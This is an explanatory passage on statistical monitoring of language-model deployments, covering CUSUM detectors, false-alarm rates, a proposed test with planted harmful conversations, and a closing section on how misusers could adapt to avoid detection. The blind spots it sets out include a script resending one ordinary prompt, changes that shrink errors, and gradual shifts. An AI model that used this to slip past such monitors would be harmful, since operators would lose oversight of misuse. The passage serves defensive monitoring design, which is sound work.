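In a language-model test, a small model answered multiple-choice and similar questions, with harder ones arriving from step 200. The true average error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. Better judges led to earlier alarms, on average at step 509 with the weakest model and step 450 with GPT-4.1. The false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target.

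The gain for misuse monitoring would also be moderate. Suppose the "error" is that a conversation is misuse, and the judge is the classifier from the running example, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Its flags have a correlation of 0.63 with true misuse, so even running it on unlimited conversations would reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision by only about 40%. Because only one conversation in 800 is misuse, the remaining 60% would still require people to read a large number of conversations.

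Both methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm and track the average since monitoring began, so they are slow to detect a rise after a long quiet period. If the error rate is normal for a year and then rises by twice the tolerance, the average takes another year to pass the limit. Lorden's construction avoids this delay by starting a new test at every step, but at the 25% false-alarm probability that Zhang and colleagues use by default, it guarantees an ARL of only four steps. Like Leong's detectors, both methods detect when a model has got worse but not where.

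### A CUSUM on a model's own errors

A November 2026 paper needs neither labels nor examples of the change. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026), in *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams*, train a model to predict or reconstruct normal data and then monitor its errors, on the assumption that unfamiliar data will make them larger or more variable. If e is the latest error, capped so that a single spike can't dominate, and μ and σ² are the normal mean and variance of the errors, the statistic is

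W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + (e_t − μ)² − σ² − c).

The allowance c makes W fall on average in normal conditions. The paper proves a lower bound on the ARL and an upper bound on the expected delay. Both bounds hold for independent errors and for some kinds of dependent data.

The most relevant test used recorded network traffic instead of prompts. Each of 1,000 streams had 50 steps of normal traffic followed by up to 150 steps of a randomly chosen attack. CUSUM missed none of the attacks and took 18.5 steps on average to detect them. It raised an alarm before the attack began in 1.2% of streams, which implies an ARL of only about 4,100 steps. With one step per conversation, the operator in the example would get 24 false alarms a day.

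The guarantees also assume that μ and σ² are known almost exactly, and Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos leave the effect of estimating them to future work. If the average of (e − μ)² under normal conditions exceeds σ² by more than c, W climbs even though nothing has changed.

Misuse is also harder to detect because harmful prompts need not look unfamiliar. A script that resends one ordinary-looking prompt thousands of times would make traffic easier to predict, and the paper acknowledges that its test can't detect a change that makes errors smaller. The published version monitors a single stream, so it detects when errors grow but not where. An operator could find out where by running one such CUSUM per region.

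### The missing test

No published study appears to have tested a CUSUM combined with a spatial scan on language-model misuse. The monitoring-by-betting study and WATCH don't search regions of prompts, although the betting study's yes-or-no questions give some idea of what changed. The delays and overlaps calculated for the running example are therefore predictions, which an operator could check against stored traffic.

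The test would use several months of conversations, all scored by one version of the classifier and sorted into one frozen partition. The operator would estimate baselines from the earliest part, set the threshold on the next and keep the last for testing. Public data would be enough to try out the software but not to run the test, since the roughly 100,000 public conversations that Sheahan and Carroll used amount to one day of traffic in the example.

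Testers would then plant rises of known size in known cells. It is better to do this by inserting known harmful conversations, such as confirmed cases from another period, and processing them like all the others. Adding flags directly to the table of counts would leave out the errors of the classifier and the topic model. If the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.8, inserting 12 or 13 conversations a day across the five cells would produce about ten extra flags a day, matching the tripling in the example. Two weeks of this would require about 175 conversations.

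For one CUSUM per branch of the topic tree, tuned to the size of the rise where it is known, the earlier calculations give roughly these predictions:

| Planted change | Delay | Overlap of named and affected cells |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse rises fivefold in five cells that form a branch | 2.6 days | close to 100% |
| Misuse triples in the same cells | 7 days | close to 100% |
| Misuse rises fivefold in five cells split between two branches | 6 days | 43% |
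| Traffic triples in the five cells at the same misuse rate | no true alarm | – |
| A new classifier triples flags in the five cells | 2.6 days | close to 100%, but misuse hasn't changed |

The detector is expected to fail the test in the last row, but the test is worth including because it would show whether the people who read the flagged conversations notice that the classifier is responsible. The rises should start on random dates, and some should grow slowly or last only a day. Every competing design, such as a CUSUM on the total followed by a scan, should use the same baselines and have the same measured ARL.

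Testers should run each stream twice, with and without the planted conversations, an idea drawn from Leong's matched streams. If the detector also raises an alarm on the unplanted version by the same date, the alarm on the planted version doesn't count as a detection. Testers should assign a missed rise the maximum delay, as Neill did with undetected outbreaks, because averaging only the successes would favour a detector that finds just the easy cases. They should measure overlap on the day of the alarm and again a week later. It would also help to report how often the detector both raises an alarm and reaches an overlap of at least 50%.

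The ARL is the hardest of the three scores to measure. Estimating an ARL of 1,000 days to within about 10% takes around 100 false alarms, or 100,000 days of traffic. Testers could build streams that long by resampling whole weeks, which keeps weekday patterns and most bursts, but these streams can't include any kind of harmless week that the original months lacked. A check that needs much less data, and can use real traffic, is to lower the threshold until the predicted ARL is 30 days. Testers should then see about six false alarms over 180 quiet days. If the calibration were right, they would see twelve or more only 2% of the time, so that many would be good evidence that it is wrong.

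### Users who react to monitoring

Unlike planted conversations, people who misuse a model may react to the detector by changing what they ask, how they ask it or when, especially after the operator has blocked requests or banned accounts. Leong lists adaptation by adversaries among the reasons future prompts may not resemble those used for calibration.

None of the guarantees covers users who adapt to avoid detection. The bounds on false alarms can hold even if a careful group goes undetected, and the results on delay assume a lasting change, which people who know about the monitoring may avoid producing. Replayed traffic can't show how users would adapt to new monitoring, because its users were reacting to whatever monitoring existed at the time. Delays measured on replayed traffic apply to people who don't change their behavior, and are probably too short for anyone trying not to be noticed.
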